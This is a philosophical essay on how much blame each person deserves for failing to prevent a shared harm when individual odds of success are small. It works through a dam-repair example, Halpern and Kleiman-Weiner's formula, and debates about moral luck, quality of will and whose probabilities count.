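# Blame for failing to avert a shared harm when each person's chance of success was small

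## The question, with an example

Some harms threaten many people, and many others could help prevent them, though each has only a small chance of making the difference. When nobody helps and the harm happens, it is unclear how much blame each person who didn't help deserves, and for what. Philosophers, political theorists and a few computer scientists have studied the problem, usually through cases such as an overfished lake or a disaster inside a large organisation. It now also comes up in arguments about the companies that build artificial intelligence. A natural answer is that someone who could hardly have changed anything can hardly be to blame. However, a person's chance of changing anything can be small for quite different reasons, and an example helps to distinguish them.

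A dam above a town of 1,000 people is failing. Fifty residents know about the danger and know how to work on the dam, and each could spend the night on repairs, losing no more than a night's sleep. None of them comes, and before morning the dam breaks and destroys the town.

### Three ways for a chance to be small

The story so far leaves out what the work would have achieved. In version A, each resident who goes has an independent 2% chance of fixing the dam. If all fifty go, the chance that they all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that the dam is fixed is about 64%.

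In version B, the dam is certain to hold if at least 30 residents come and certain to break if fewer do. Each resident thinks that every other resident has only a 20% chance of coming, so she expects about ten of the other 49. Her presence makes a difference only if exactly 29 others come. If the others decide independently, the probability of that is less than two in a billion.

In version C, the dam is almost past saving. Each worker who helps adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that it holds, so even if all fifty help, that chance is only 5%.

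A person's *individual chance* is how much her contribution would lower the probability of the harm, given what the others do. The *group chance* is how much the participants could lower that probability by acting together. The table gives both for the dam, in percentage points.

| Version | One worker, if nobody else comes | One worker, if the other 49 all come | All 50 instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
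| A: independent 2% chances | 2 | about 0.7 | about 64 |
| B: 30 workers needed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C: 0.1 points per worker | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

So "a small chance" can describe three different situations. In version A, one resident has a small chance of success, but all of them together have a large one. In version C, even the whole group has a small chance. In version B, the chance is small only because each resident expects the rest to stay at home. If she thought every neighbour had a 60% chance of coming instead of 20%, her individual chance would rise to about 11%, with no change in the dam or in what she can do.

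Version B resembles an example in Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019). A hundred fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each believes that ten others very probably will, concludes that restraint on his part would save nothing, and overfishes. The fish die out. Each man's chance of saving the fish was close to zero, and it is hard to fault his forecast, since it came true. But the fishermen made it come true by acting on it, and Friedenberg and Halpern regard the group as plainly to blame. The residents in version B are in the same position, and it counts further against them that any thirty of them could have saved the town without luck.

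The word "marginal" tends to blur these cases because it has two senses. In everyday speech, a marginal effect is a slight one. In economics, the marginal effect of a contribution is the difference that one more contribution makes, which can be any size. Suppose 29 residents in version B are already at the dam. The marginal effect of a thirtieth is then the whole difference between losing the town and saving it. People who say that somebody's effect was "only marginal" often shift from the economist's sense to the everyday one, as if one person's addition to what others were doing had to be small.

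### The graded view

Most of what follows examines the *graded view*, which holds that a person's blame for failing to avert a harm is proportional to their individual chance of averting it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned a view of this kind into a formula in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The formula uses the chances the person saw, or ought to have seen, before acting. It also allows for how much the person would have had to sacrifice, since we don't much blame someone for declining to give up their own life to save another's. In the dam example, each person would have to give up a night's sleep to help, so only the chances vary.

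The graded view gives an odd ranking when applied to the dam. A resident in version A who expected nobody else to come bears 2% of the blame she would bear if she could have saved the town for certain. The figure is 0.1% in version C and less than two billionths in version B, although B is the only version in which the residents could have guaranteed the town's survival. A resident in version C, whose town was very probably doomed whatever anyone did, comes out more than 500,000 times as blameworthy as one in version B, whose town thirty people could have saved. A defender of the graded view can reply that the resident in version B did face hopeless odds that night, and that it is unfair to judge her by what thirty people might have done. The reply has some force, but it makes her blame depend on how she expected the others to behave, and each of them can use the same excuse by pointing to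 how they expected her to behave.

### Wrongdoing, causing and blame

"It was their fault" can mean that the residents acted wrongly, that they caused the loss of the town, or that they deserve blame for it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

A person can act wrongly without deserving blame, most obviously through ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who begins her take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still on the ground, is on. She ought not to take off, but on one influential account, whether she is to blame for doing so depends on whether she is to blame for not knowing. A resident would be in a similar position if the dam's engineer had assured him that all was well, so the example stipulates that all fifty knew of the danger. Blame may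 also be possible without wrongdoing. According to the same article, some philosophers would blame a person who does what he mistakenly believes to be wrong, such as a resident who stays in bed thinking that he is abandoning the town when the alarm is false.

Causing a harm is different again. People cause many things that they could not have foreseen and that nobody would hold them responsible for. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues that people can also be responsible for an outcome they did not cause. In her example, a chemical plant will explode unless two workers in separate rooms, with no time to talk, each press a button at the same moment. Both keep reading their magazines. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other was not going to press the button, and Sartorio concludes that neither worker's omission caused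 it. She still holds each of them responsible, because otherwise each would escape responsibility through the other's misconduct. Her case has the same structure as version B of the dam example, with two residents and a threshold of two.

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023) disagree with Sartorio about causation. In *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, they discuss three boat owners, Ann, Beth and Claire, who all use a cheap and poisonous paint. The lake's ecosystem would survive if any two of them switched to a cleaner paint, but none does, and the ecosystem collapses. Gunnemyr and Touborg hold that each owner's lack of care is a cause of the collapse, and that each is to blame for it. They reach much the same verdict about blame as Sartorio despite differing over causation, which is a good reason not to settle the question of blame by settling the question of causation.

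### What a person is to blame for, and how much

Gunnemyr and Touborg also give Ann a defence. She admits that she may be to blame for using the paint but denies that she is to blame for the collapse, because given how Beth and Claire behaved, her own indifference made no difference. Her defence concerns the *scope* of her blameworthiness, which is what she is to blame for, rather than its *degree*, which is how much blame she deserves for it. The literature takes this distinction from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who drew it in 2002. Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, illustrate it with a broken promise. The scope may stay the same (breaking the promise) while the degree varies with whether the speaker meant to break it or could have foreseen that she would. Scope can also vary while degree stays the same. If two drivers are equally drunk, and one kills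 somebody while the other gets home without incident, the driver who killed is to blame for more things, but on this way of thinking both are to blame to the same degree.

At the dam, the scope of a resident's blame might include only her staying at home, part of the loss, or the loss of the whole town. Philosophers have proposed rival principles for dividing what a group is to blame for among its members. The degree of her blame depends on other things, such as why she stayed at home. If one resident stayed to watch television and another to look after a feverish child, nobody would blame them equally.

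The distinction matters here because "only slightly to blame" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person bears a low degree of blame for the loss of the town, as the graded view holds. It can also mean that the loss falls outside the scope of her blame and that she is to blame only for her own refusal. That refusal may have been very bad, so she may deserve a lot of blame even if she is not to blame for the loss of the town.

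"Failing to avert the harm" is similarly ambiguous. One resident refuses to go, another does a little work and leaves after an hour, and a third works through the night as well as anyone could. The dam breaks anyway. All three failed to avert the harm, but the third is not to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) reports a parallel from the philosopher David Enoch, in which a basketball coach must choose who takes the last shot of a tied game. We judge how sensible the choice was by the odds at the time, whether or not the ball goes in. In version A, someone who works alone and flawlessly will fail 98 times in 100, so failure alone is almost no evidence of how hard she tried. If the resident who left after an hour is to blame, it is for doing less than she could have.

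Refusing to try is different from trying and failing, even when an attempt would have failed. Sartorio considers a man who sees a child drowning, believes he could save it and deliberately walks on, unaware that sharks in the water would have stopped him. He seems responsible for not trying, though not for the death. The fifty residents also refused to try, and their refusals don't count as failed attempts just because most attempts would have failed in versions A and C.

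### Many hands and moral luck

Two older debates lie behind the question. One concerns what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the results. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) extends the point to oil spills, bank failures and the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and rejects an excuse that large organisations make especially tempting: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. The resident in version B can offer the reverse excuse, that nobody else was coming and so her coming would have changed nothing. In versions A and C this excuse is false, since even a lone worker improves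 the odds. The dam case also avoids much of the difficulty in Thompson's problem, which comes from many people contributing in different ways. Fifty known people all omitted the same thing, and the remaining question is how much blame each deserves and for what.

The other debate is about *moral luck*, a phrase that Bernard Williams introduced and that he and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines moral luck as occurring when we can correctly judge a person morally even though a significant part of what we judge her for depends on factors beyond her control. This conflicts with the plausible *Control Principle*, on which people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it was within their control. Suppose two drivers neglect their brakes and only one of them hits a child. Most people are inclined to blame that driver more,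 though on reflection many find it hard to say why. Nagel called this luck in results, and distinguished it from luck in one's circumstances, in one's character and in the causes that lead one to act. The fifty residents would differ only by luck in results from fifty people in the next valley who also did nothing, but whose dam held because the rain stopped. What a resident's neighbours are like is a matter of luck in circumstances. In version B, a resident who gives each of the others a 60% chance of coming has an individual chance more than sixty million times that of one who gives them 20%, and on the graded view her blame for staying in bed grows by the same factor. To those who accept the Control Principle, this looks like blaming her more for having more reliable neighbours. Defenders of the graded view can answer that she made a different choice, because she stayed in bed believing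 that her going might well save the town.

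## The case for blame in proportion to the chance of success

The graded view rests on a short argument:

1. How much a person is to blame for failing to avert a harm is proportional to how far she could have lowered its probability, with an allowance for what that would have cost her.
2. In a *shared low-odds task*, which is a task open to many people where each contribution has only a small chance of averting the harm, each person could have lowered the probability only slightly.
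3. So each person is only slightly to blame for the harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Given the odds, step 2 is mostly arithmetic, although people can disagree about whose odds to use. The argument depends mostly on step 1, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula is the most exact version of that step.

### The formula

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with a person who did one thing, *a*, when she could have done another, *a′*. She is unsure how the world works and what other people will do, so they list all the situations she considers possible and give each a probability. Adding up the probabilities of the situations in which *a* leads to the harm gives the probability of the harm if she does *a*. The same sum for *a′* gives the probability if she does that instead. The difference between the two is δ:

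δ = max(0, P(harm if she does *a*) − P(harm if she does *a′*))

Negative blame would make no sense, so the formula takes the maximum with zero, and someone who chose the safer option scores zero.

The score always concerns a particular harm. In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cuts one person's risk of death to 20% but doesn't help the other five. Someone who leaves the lever alone has a δ of 0.8 for that person's death and zero for the other five deaths, because pulling it would have been better only for that one person.

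So far the formula ignores sacrifice, and another case shows why that won't do. Bob could save Tom by giving up his own life. He does nothing, and Tom dies. Here δ is 1, the highest it can be, yet most of us wouldn't blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by a cost factor:

(N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)) / N

The terms c(*a*) and c(*a′*) are the expected costs to the person of what she did and of the alternative. These costs include time, effort, emotional strain and danger. Whoever is judging her chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any of her options. If the alternative would have cost her no more than what she did, the factor is 1.

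Suppose that Bob's death counts as a cost of 100 and doing nothing costs him 0. If N is 101, the factor is 1/101, and Bob's score falls from 1 to about 0.01. If N is 1,000, the factor is 0.9, and he bears most of the blame for Tom's death. The larger N is, the less the cost of acting reduces his blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and admit that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective, so we have to decide how much sacrifice morality demands before we can use the formula.

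In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) let a sacrifice excuse either completely or not at all, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's factor lets it excuse by degrees. In Braham and van Hees's example, a car-jacker tells a driver that he wants the car for a bank robbery and threatens to kill the driver unless he hands it over. The driver gives it up, and innocent people are injured in the robbery. They say that nobody could reasonably demand that the driver resist, so they don't count resisting among his alternatives.

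People usually have more than one alternative, so the formula scores each one and keeps the highest score. For example, a resident at the dam could spend the night on repairs, which would lower the probability of a breach by 2 percentage points at a cost of 1. She could also crawl into a flooded pipe, which would lower it by 10 points but would probably drown her, at a cost of 9. With N at 10, the repairs give 0.02 × 9/10 = 0.018 and the pipe gives 0.10 × 1/10 = 0.01. Her score is therefore 0.018, and refusing to enter the pipe adds nothing to her blame.

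Taking the highest score also restricts what counts as a low-odds task. If one phone call would have brought an army engineering unit to the dam, a resident who stayed in bed could have made a breach much less likely, and pointing out how little she could have done with a shovel would be no defense. Step 2 holds for a person only if every option she could reasonably have taken had poor odds. The dam example meets this condition by assuming that she could do nothing except work on the dam.

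### Scores for the fifty residents

Here *a* is staying at home and *a′* is going to the dam. Every resident would lose the same night's sleep by helping, so it is simplest to leave out the cost factor. The score is then just δ, a resident's individual chance of success.

In version A, a resident who expects nobody else to come faces a certain breach if she stays at home and a 0.98 probability of one if she goes:

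δ = 1 − 0.98 = 0.02

If she expects all 49 others to come, the dam breaks only if all of them fail, or all of them and she fail:

δ = 0.98⁴⁹ − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.3716 − 0.3642 ≈ 0.007

Her score falls by almost two-thirds because one of the others may well fix the dam without her.

In version B, she makes a difference only if exactly 29 of the other 49 residents come, each with a probability of 0.2:

δ = C(49, 29) × 0.2²⁹ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.00000000175

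C(49, 29), the number of ways to pick 29 people out of 49, is about 28 trillion. Even with that many possible groups, each one is so unlikely to be the group that turns up that her chance is less than two in a billion.

In version C, δ is 0.001, however many others come.

No resident in any version scores above 0.02, although all fifty knew the harm was coming and did nothing to prevent it. Anyone who finds this hard to accept will want to know what supports step 1.

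### Why blame might follow the odds

Much of the support comes from cases of people putting others at risk. In *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, Placani and Broadhead (2021) discuss what they call the "blameworthiness tracks risk" thesis, on which a person deserves more blame the greater the risk she culpably imposes on others, other things being equal. They remark that the thesis seems almost banal. For example, threatening somebody with a gun is worse than threatening her with a pillow.

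In Placani and Broadhead's more careful example, Rob knowingly and without justification exposes Anne to an 80% risk of injury, and she is injured. In a second version, the risk is 20% and Anne suffers the same injury. Placani and Broadhead hold that Rob is more to blame in the 80% version, because we can attribute the injury more to him and less to chance.

In another of their examples, Rob is deciding whether to fire a ten-chamber pistol at Anne. If her death has a value of −100, the expected value of firing is −10 with one bullet in the pistol and −50 with five. Neither shot is justifiable, but firing with five bullets is harder to justify, so Rob would be more to blame for it. Someone who thinks that luck in results should make no difference to blame can accept this reasoning too, since it depends only on the risk at the moment of choice and not on whether Anne dies.

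Criminal law also seems to support tying blame to probability. Recklessness is, roughly, knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and Placani and Broadhead quote the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth's remark that "the degree of culpability surely varies according to the magnitude of the risk." Foresight that a result was virtually certain can support a finding that the defendant intended it, while a low probability can count against that finding. Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg, in their work on gauging the seriousness of crimes, likewise measure a crime's harm by the injury "done or risked".

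Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, reaches a similar view about responsibility for outcomes, which is narrower than blame. One person punctures a tyre in excellent condition, and another punctures a tyre that was about to go flat anyway. Both ensure a flat tyre, but the first is more responsible for it because she raised its probability by more. Vallentyne concludes that people are responsible for the change in probability that their choice produces, provided they foresaw it.

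Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare what a person did with the alternatives she had. Vallentyne instead compares the probability of the outcome after her choice with the probability just before it, which depends partly on how likely she was to choose as she did. Suppose a resident in version A expects nobody else to come and was 90% likely to stay at home. Before she chose, the probability of a breach was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.998. By staying she raised it to 1, so she is responsible for a shift of 0.002. A dependable neighbour who was 90% likely to come but stays at home this once is responsible for a shift of 0.018, nine times as much. It seems unfair to be harder on the person who usually helps. Vallentyne accepts that people are less responsible for doing what they were always likely to do, but adds that they may also be responsible for the earlier choices that made them like that.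 The figures at the dam are small on either measure.

The theory of causation also offers support. Beckers (2023) points out in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that, leaving cost aside, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score is the same as the Eells measure, which philosophers of science already use for causal strength. So anyone who thinks that responsibility for an outcome should follow the strength of a person's causal contribution has a reason to accept something like step 1, whatever they think of the pistol example.

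Beckers agrees that the probability of the harm should take priority over the probability that one's own act causes it. In one example, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will throw a switch and set off a bomb. He throws a second switch, which guarantees the explosion. Because of the way the bomb is wired, throwing his switch has only a 40% chance of being a cause of the explosion, while leaving it alone would have had a 60% chance. Throwing it therefore made him less likely to be a cause, but he is still plainly responsible because he raised the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

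Beckers disagrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about cases where δ is zero. Each of the ten members of a firing squad knows that the other nine will shoot, so nobody's shot changes the probability that the prisoner dies. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, all ten therefore score zero and nobody is responsible for the death. Vallentyne's measure gives nearly the same answer if the squad is well trained, because the death was almost certain before any of them chose to fire. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Braham and van Hees similarly hold a sniper responsible even though a second sniper was going to kill the victim anyway, because the first could have avoided being one of the causes.

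To deal with such cases, Beckers adds a second term to the measure: the amount by which an act raises the probability of *causing* the outcome, multiplied by a weight α. He counts something as a cause, roughly, if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, and if the alternative would not have brought about the outcome in the same way. In version B of the dam case, any 21 absences guarantee a breach, because at most 29 people can then come. By staying at home, each resident was therefore almost certain to be a cause of the breach, and by going she would not have been one, so her score rises from less than two billionths to about α. In version A, her absence is a cause only if her work would have succeeded, which had a 2% chance, so the new term adds only 0.02 × α. Beckers doesn't say how large α should be. If it is 0.1, a resident in version B scores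 about 0.1 and one in version A about 0.022, which reverses the graded view's ranking. Beckers is measuring responsibility, which he regards as a precondition of blame, so the result doesn't translate directly into blame. But it shows that one can keep the change in probability as the leading consideration without concluding that the residents in version B are almost innocent.

Even if we set the firing squad aside, the examples suggest only that more risk means more blame, which is a weaker claim than step 1. The argument works only if blame shrinks about as fast as the odds do. With one bullet in the pistol, the expected harm is a fifth of what it is with five, but hardly anyone would think Rob only a fifth as blameworthy for pulling the trigger. Blame might instead climb steeply at first and then level off, so that a 2% risk earns half of full blame, a 20% risk earns 70% and an 80% risk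 earns 95%. Rob would still be more to blame for imposing the 80% risk than the 20% one, and recklessness would still be worse the greater the risk. Yet a resident in version A who expected nobody else to come would bear half the blame of someone who could have saved the town for certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame as a linear function of δ. Bob, Tom and the lever give us reasons to include δ and cost in the formula, but they don't establish the shape of the curve.

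Rob also creates a risk, whereas the residents fail to remove one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula treats both cases alike, because *a* can be an act or an omission, and Vallentyne treats an omission as the choice to do something else. People who think it worse to do harm than to allow it will object, but they can still grade omissions against one another. A doctor who can't be bothered to give a patient a drug that cures 80% of cases seems worse than one who can't be bothered to give a drug that cures 2%. The difference between doing and allowing may lower all the residents' scores, but it is no reason to think the odds stop mattering. A more serious exception, which Placani and Broadhead themselves raise, is people who intend a harm but have only weak means of causing it.

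### Whose estimate of the odds?

The example stipulates the probabilities used in the residents' scores. In real cases, someone has to estimate them, and the estimate could be of the true chance, the chance the person thought she had, or the chance she should have thought she had.

Proportioning blame to a person's true chance of success is hard to reconcile with the widely held view that responsibility requires some awareness of what one is doing and what could come of it. Timpe (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen as saying that we can be blamed only for consequences that are in some sense foreseeable. If a resident could have saved the dam by closing a valve that nobody knew about, her true chance of saving it was high, but it would be absurd to blame her for that reason.

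There may also be no single true chance. On one common interpretation, the probability of an event is how often events of its kind occur, but every event belongs to many kinds, which creates the *reference class problem*. Placani and Broadhead illustrate it with John, who threatens Mary with a knife. Mary is 34, has haemophilia and is trained in jujitsu. The risk that John will harm her is very high if we class her with haemophiliacs, lower with women of 34 and lower still with jujitsu masters. It would be ridiculous for John's blame to depend on which class we choose.

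The philosophers Hans Reichenbach and A. J. Ayer proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But several classes may be equally narrow, and, as the economist John Maynard Keynes pointed out, relying only on statistics means ignoring relevant things we know but have no statistics on. Placani and Broadhead imagine estimating the chance that the former figure skater Tonya Harding dies before 60. If we knew she liked to ride on the roofs of moving cars, we should raise our estimate, even without figures on how long such people live.

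The problem is worse for tasks with low odds of success. Suppose that 2% of repairs by amateurs succeed and 6% of repairs on dams of this type do. A resident's blame triples if we switch from the first class to the second. A difference of four percentage points between 80% and 84% would increase blame by only a twentieth.

Placani and Broadhead respond by using the probability that the person herself believed. John can't control which classes Mary belongs to, but he can control whether to do something he believes is dangerous, which is what matters on the Control Principle. But Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that subjective probabilities also face a version of the reference class problem, and Placani and Broadhead concede that it returns if people base their beliefs on frequencies. A resident who wants to know her chances still has to decide which past repairs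 to compare hers with. Blame doesn't require an exact probability, though. If every sensible estimate for version A lies between 1% and 6%, step 2 is true on all of them, and the dispute is over exactly how small the score should be.

Relying on a person's own beliefs would let some people off too easily. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who drinks several bottles of beer, drives and runs over a pedestrian. He may have honestly believed an accident was unlikely. They also describe a doctor who honestly believes a medicine is harmless and prescribes it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. The doctor was too lazy to read the manufacturer's literature, which warned of this danger. In both cases they replace the person's own probabilities. The doctor's degree of blame should depend on the probabilities he would have had if he had read the literature. Placani and Broadhead make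 a similar correction by asking what risk a reasonable person with the same evidence would have seen. If such a person couldn't have known that Mary had haemophilia, her condition doesn't count against John.

The formula works with any probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that we can "plug in whatever probability distribution we consider most appropriate", and Friedenberg and Halpern likewise note that the definition doesn't depend on whose beliefs they are. The person using the formula therefore has to make an important moral judgement about whose probabilities to use. The driver and the doctor both underestimated a danger, but a resident in version A might overestimate her chance of fixing the dam, believing it to be 50%, and stay in bed anyway. She scores 0.5 on her own probabilities and 0.02 on a reasonable person's. It isn't obvious that she is less blameworthy than she would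 have been if she had been right.

### Convenient pessimism

If the graded view measured the chance of success by a person's own estimate, she could escape blame by deceiving herself. A resident who talked herself into believing that the dam was past saving would bear no blame for failing to help. We usually have some reason to want to know how risky our actions are, but someone who doesn't want to help has a reason to believe that helping is useless.

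Such a belief can itself be blameworthy. Placani and Broadhead say that a mistaken belief may be culpable when a person ought to have known better, ought to have tried to find out or had the correct information readily available. It is harder to say how far the person is then to blame for the harm that results. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard who pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have lived if the lifeguard had used the procedure designed for infants. She doesn't know that procedure because she left her training early to smoke, aware that she might miss something important.

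One way to assess her is to trace her blame back to that earlier choice, as Vallentyne thinks a drunk person can be responsible for injuring somebody because he chose to start drinking. On the graded view, however, she would get very little blame this way. When she went out to smoke, the chance that missing those ten minutes would one day lead to a child's death was tiny, perhaps one in ten thousand, so her score would be 0.0001. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of the doctor suggests asking instead what she would have believed at the poolside if she had finished the course. She would have known how to save the infant, so her score would be close to 1. A defender of the graded view has good reason to prefer this second method, because careless ignorance seldom looks dangerous when a person chooses it.

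Some false beliefs are nobody's fault, and these mitigate blame, but they don't excuse everything. Vallentyne (2011), in *Responsibility and False Beliefs*, deals only with people who aren't responsible for their mistakes. In one case, a woman wrongly believes that her house is about to collapse and goes out into the rain without an umbrella. She is still partly responsible for getting wet, because somebody with the same false belief could have taken an umbrella. Similarly, a resident who sincerely thought that the dam was past saving would have a reason not to spend the night repairing it, but also an urgent reason to warn the people living below. Her pessimism would not excuse a failure to warn them.

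Her behaviour is also evidence of what she really believed. Theorists of subjective probability often measure people's beliefs by the bets they are willing to make. Staying in bed is weak evidence of this kind, because it was easy to do whatever she believed. But if she says the dam was certain to break and yet she left her new car parked in the main street below it, we have reason to doubt her.

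Correcting a resident's self-serving belief changes little in versions A and C. Her score rises from zero to 0.02 in A, if she expected nobody else to come, and from zero to 0.001 in C. She may deserve criticism for deceiving herself, but her odds really were poor, so on the graded view she is still only slightly to blame for the loss of the town.

Version B is different because the resident's pessimism is about other people, and she could have asked them. In an example from Braham and van Hees, Joan wants to go to a wedding with two friends and telephones them both. One would rather go to a concert, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three of them do. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend instead. Braham and van Hees hold her responsible for missing the wedding, but not for the fact that the three of them weren't there together, because she had good grounds for thinking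 that this wouldn't happen. Joan's excuse depends on her phone calls, so a resident who assumed the worst about 49 neighbours without speaking to any of them doesn't have it.

People can be right for bad reasons, so her forecast wasn't justified just because her neighbours did stay at home. The fishermen also seemed hard to fault because their forecast came true. If a few calls would have given her evidence that each neighbour was 60% likely to come, she should have used that figure, and her score would have been about 0.11. Smaller errors matter too. Putting each neighbour's chance at 25% instead of 20% would have multiplied her score by nearly 180.

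Her tiny score also depends on her being sure of her forecast. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula averages over all the situations she thinks possible, so it should take account of any doubts she has. Suppose she is 99% confident that each neighbour has a 20% chance of coming, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the figure is 60%. Her individual chance is then about 0.01 × 0.11, or 0.0011, which is more than 600,000 times her original score and slightly more than the score of a resident in version C. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the figure is 60%, her individual chance is about 0.011. These numbers are still small, so step 2 still holds in version B. But she gets a score of less than two in a billion only if she is nearly certain how 49 other people will behave, and a resident who hadn't asked any of them wasn't justified in being that certain.

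## Blame for the harm and blame for not trying

Whether a resident's work has a 2% or a 90% chance of saving the dam is largely a matter of luck, and many philosophers think blame should depend more on the person herself. On *quality-of-will* accounts, people deserve blame when their conduct shows malice or too little concern for others, and the worse the attitude, the more blame they deserve. If a resident's blame depends on how much she cares about the people living below the dam, poor odds don't by themselves make her less blameworthy, and step 1 of the argument is false.

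### Two chemicals

Placani and Broadhead find it natural to think that blame increases with risk, but they also give the best counterexample. Devin decides to blind his husband, Angel, and searches the darknet for a chemical to put in Angel's contact lens solution. In one scenario, he finds a chemical with a 10% chance of blinding Angel. In another, the same amount of searching turns up one with a 60% chance. In both scenarios, he buys the chemical and uses it.

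Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula makes Devin six times as blameworthy with the stronger chemical. Placani and Broadhead think he is equally blameworthy in both scenarios because he has the same desire, makes the same decision and goes to the same trouble. Only the goods on sale differ, and he has no control over those. Placani and Broadhead add that a rational person who wants a result will choose the most effective means to it, so Devin would have bought the stronger chemical if he had come across it.

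This is consistent with Rob being more to blame for firing at Anne with five bullets in the pistol than with one. Rob loads the pistol himself, so the number of bullets is a sign of what he is willing to do to her, whereas Devin uses whichever chemical is on sale. If both chemicals had been on sale at the same price and Devin had picked the weaker one, we might suspect that he half hoped to fail. People who impose greater risks are often more to blame because their choice of how much risk to impose reveals their attitudes.

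Placani and Broadhead think risk and blame are still linked where people freely choose how to carry out their decisions, but not where luck determines the means. They concede that their argument assumes luck can't affect how much blame a person deserves. Someone who rejects that assumption can say that Devin did something worse with the stronger chemical. Angel would rather face a 10% risk of blindness than a 60% one, so perhaps the greater risk was itself a greater harm to him.

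### From Devin to the residents

Devin wants to cause the harm, while a resident who stays at home usually has nothing against the town and just wants to sleep. A more reliable chemical would make Devin's plan more attractive to him, so using a weak one doesn't show restraint. A better chance of saving the dam would give the resident more reason to get up, so staying in bed when the chance is 2% is weaker evidence of indifference than staying in bed when it is 90%.

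Suppose a resident's threshold is the smallest chance of saving the town for which she would give up a night's sleep. The more she cares about the town, the lower her threshold. If she stays at home when her chance is 90%, her threshold is above 90% and she must care very little. But if she stays at home when her chance is 2%, her threshold could be 3% or 95%. On a quality-of-will account, then, the odds matter as evidence of how much she cares. Low odds leave us unsure how little she cares, but they don't make her only 2% as blameworthy as she would otherwise be.

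The Devin case applies directly only to a resident who wants the dam to break, perhaps because he hates his neighbours or has insured a worthless house. He would have stayed away whatever his odds of success, so the low odds do not lessen his blame.

### Would she have come at 90%?

We learn so little from a refusal at 2% that we should also ask what the resident would have done with better odds. Suppose two residents in version A, Nora and Ruth, expect nobody else to come. Nora would have gone to the dam if she had had a 90% chance of fixing it, but she didn't think 2% was worth the trouble. Ruth would have stayed in bed at 90% too. A fifty-first resident, Lena, does have a 90% chance because she owns an excavator, and she also stays in bed.

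On the graded view, Nora and Ruth each score 0.02 and Lena scores 0.9, so Lena is 45 times as blameworthy as Ruth, although Ruth would have done the same in her place. A quality-of-will account makes Ruth more blameworthy than Nora, but it could rank Ruth and Lena equally or put Lena higher. Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, describes two explanations of why we give people more credit for difficult good deeds. The difficulty may only help us see how much they care, or a difficult deed may express more care than an easy one. If behaviour only reveals an attitude that was already there, Ruth and Lena are equally to blame, and Lena's refusal is just clearer evidence of her attitude. If blame depends on what the refusal itself expresses, Lena's was worse, because she turned down a far better chance of saving the town. Hartford doesn't choose between the explanations.

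Michael Zimmerman, who distinguished the scope of blame from its degree, would agree with those who consider Ruth as blameworthy as Lena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of George, who shoots Henry for insulting him, and Georg, who would have shot Henrik for the same reason but is deaf and never heard the insults. Zimmerman thinks Georg is just as blameworthy as George, even though there is nothing Georg is to blame *for*. On this view, a great many people are gravely blameworthy because of things they would have done but never had the occasion to do.

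The philosopher Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows that he would give in if he drove past, so he takes another road. He would have broken his promise if he had driven past, but he is surely less blameworthy than if he had actually broken it. Similarly, a resident who knew that she would never get up by herself might ask a neighbour to drag her out of bed. Zimmerman answers that we should consider everything a person would do in all sorts of circumstances, and that some of it may count in her favour.

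There may also be no fact about what Nora would have done at 90%, so it is safer to use the question to find out why she stayed at home. If the low odds were her reason, she must have thought about them. A resident who never asked how likely the repairs were to work can't credibly claim that 2% put her off, and "I'd have come if there had been any real hope" is easy to say after the dam has failed. A resident who would have come at 90% can still be to blame. If her threshold was 85%, she would have chosen a night's sleep over an 80% chance of saving the town.

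### Equally to blame, for different things

Sartorio's man who walked past a drowning child, unaware of the sharks, seemed responsible for not trying but not for the death. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* reaches the same verdict on a similar case. Another man might ignore a child he could have saved. If both men believed they could save a child and neither could be bothered, Zimmerman's distinction lets us say that they are equally to blame, though only the second is to blame for a death. Likewise, if the stronger chemical blinds Angel and the weaker one doesn't, Devin is to blame for blindness in only one scenario, but he may be equally blameworthy in both.

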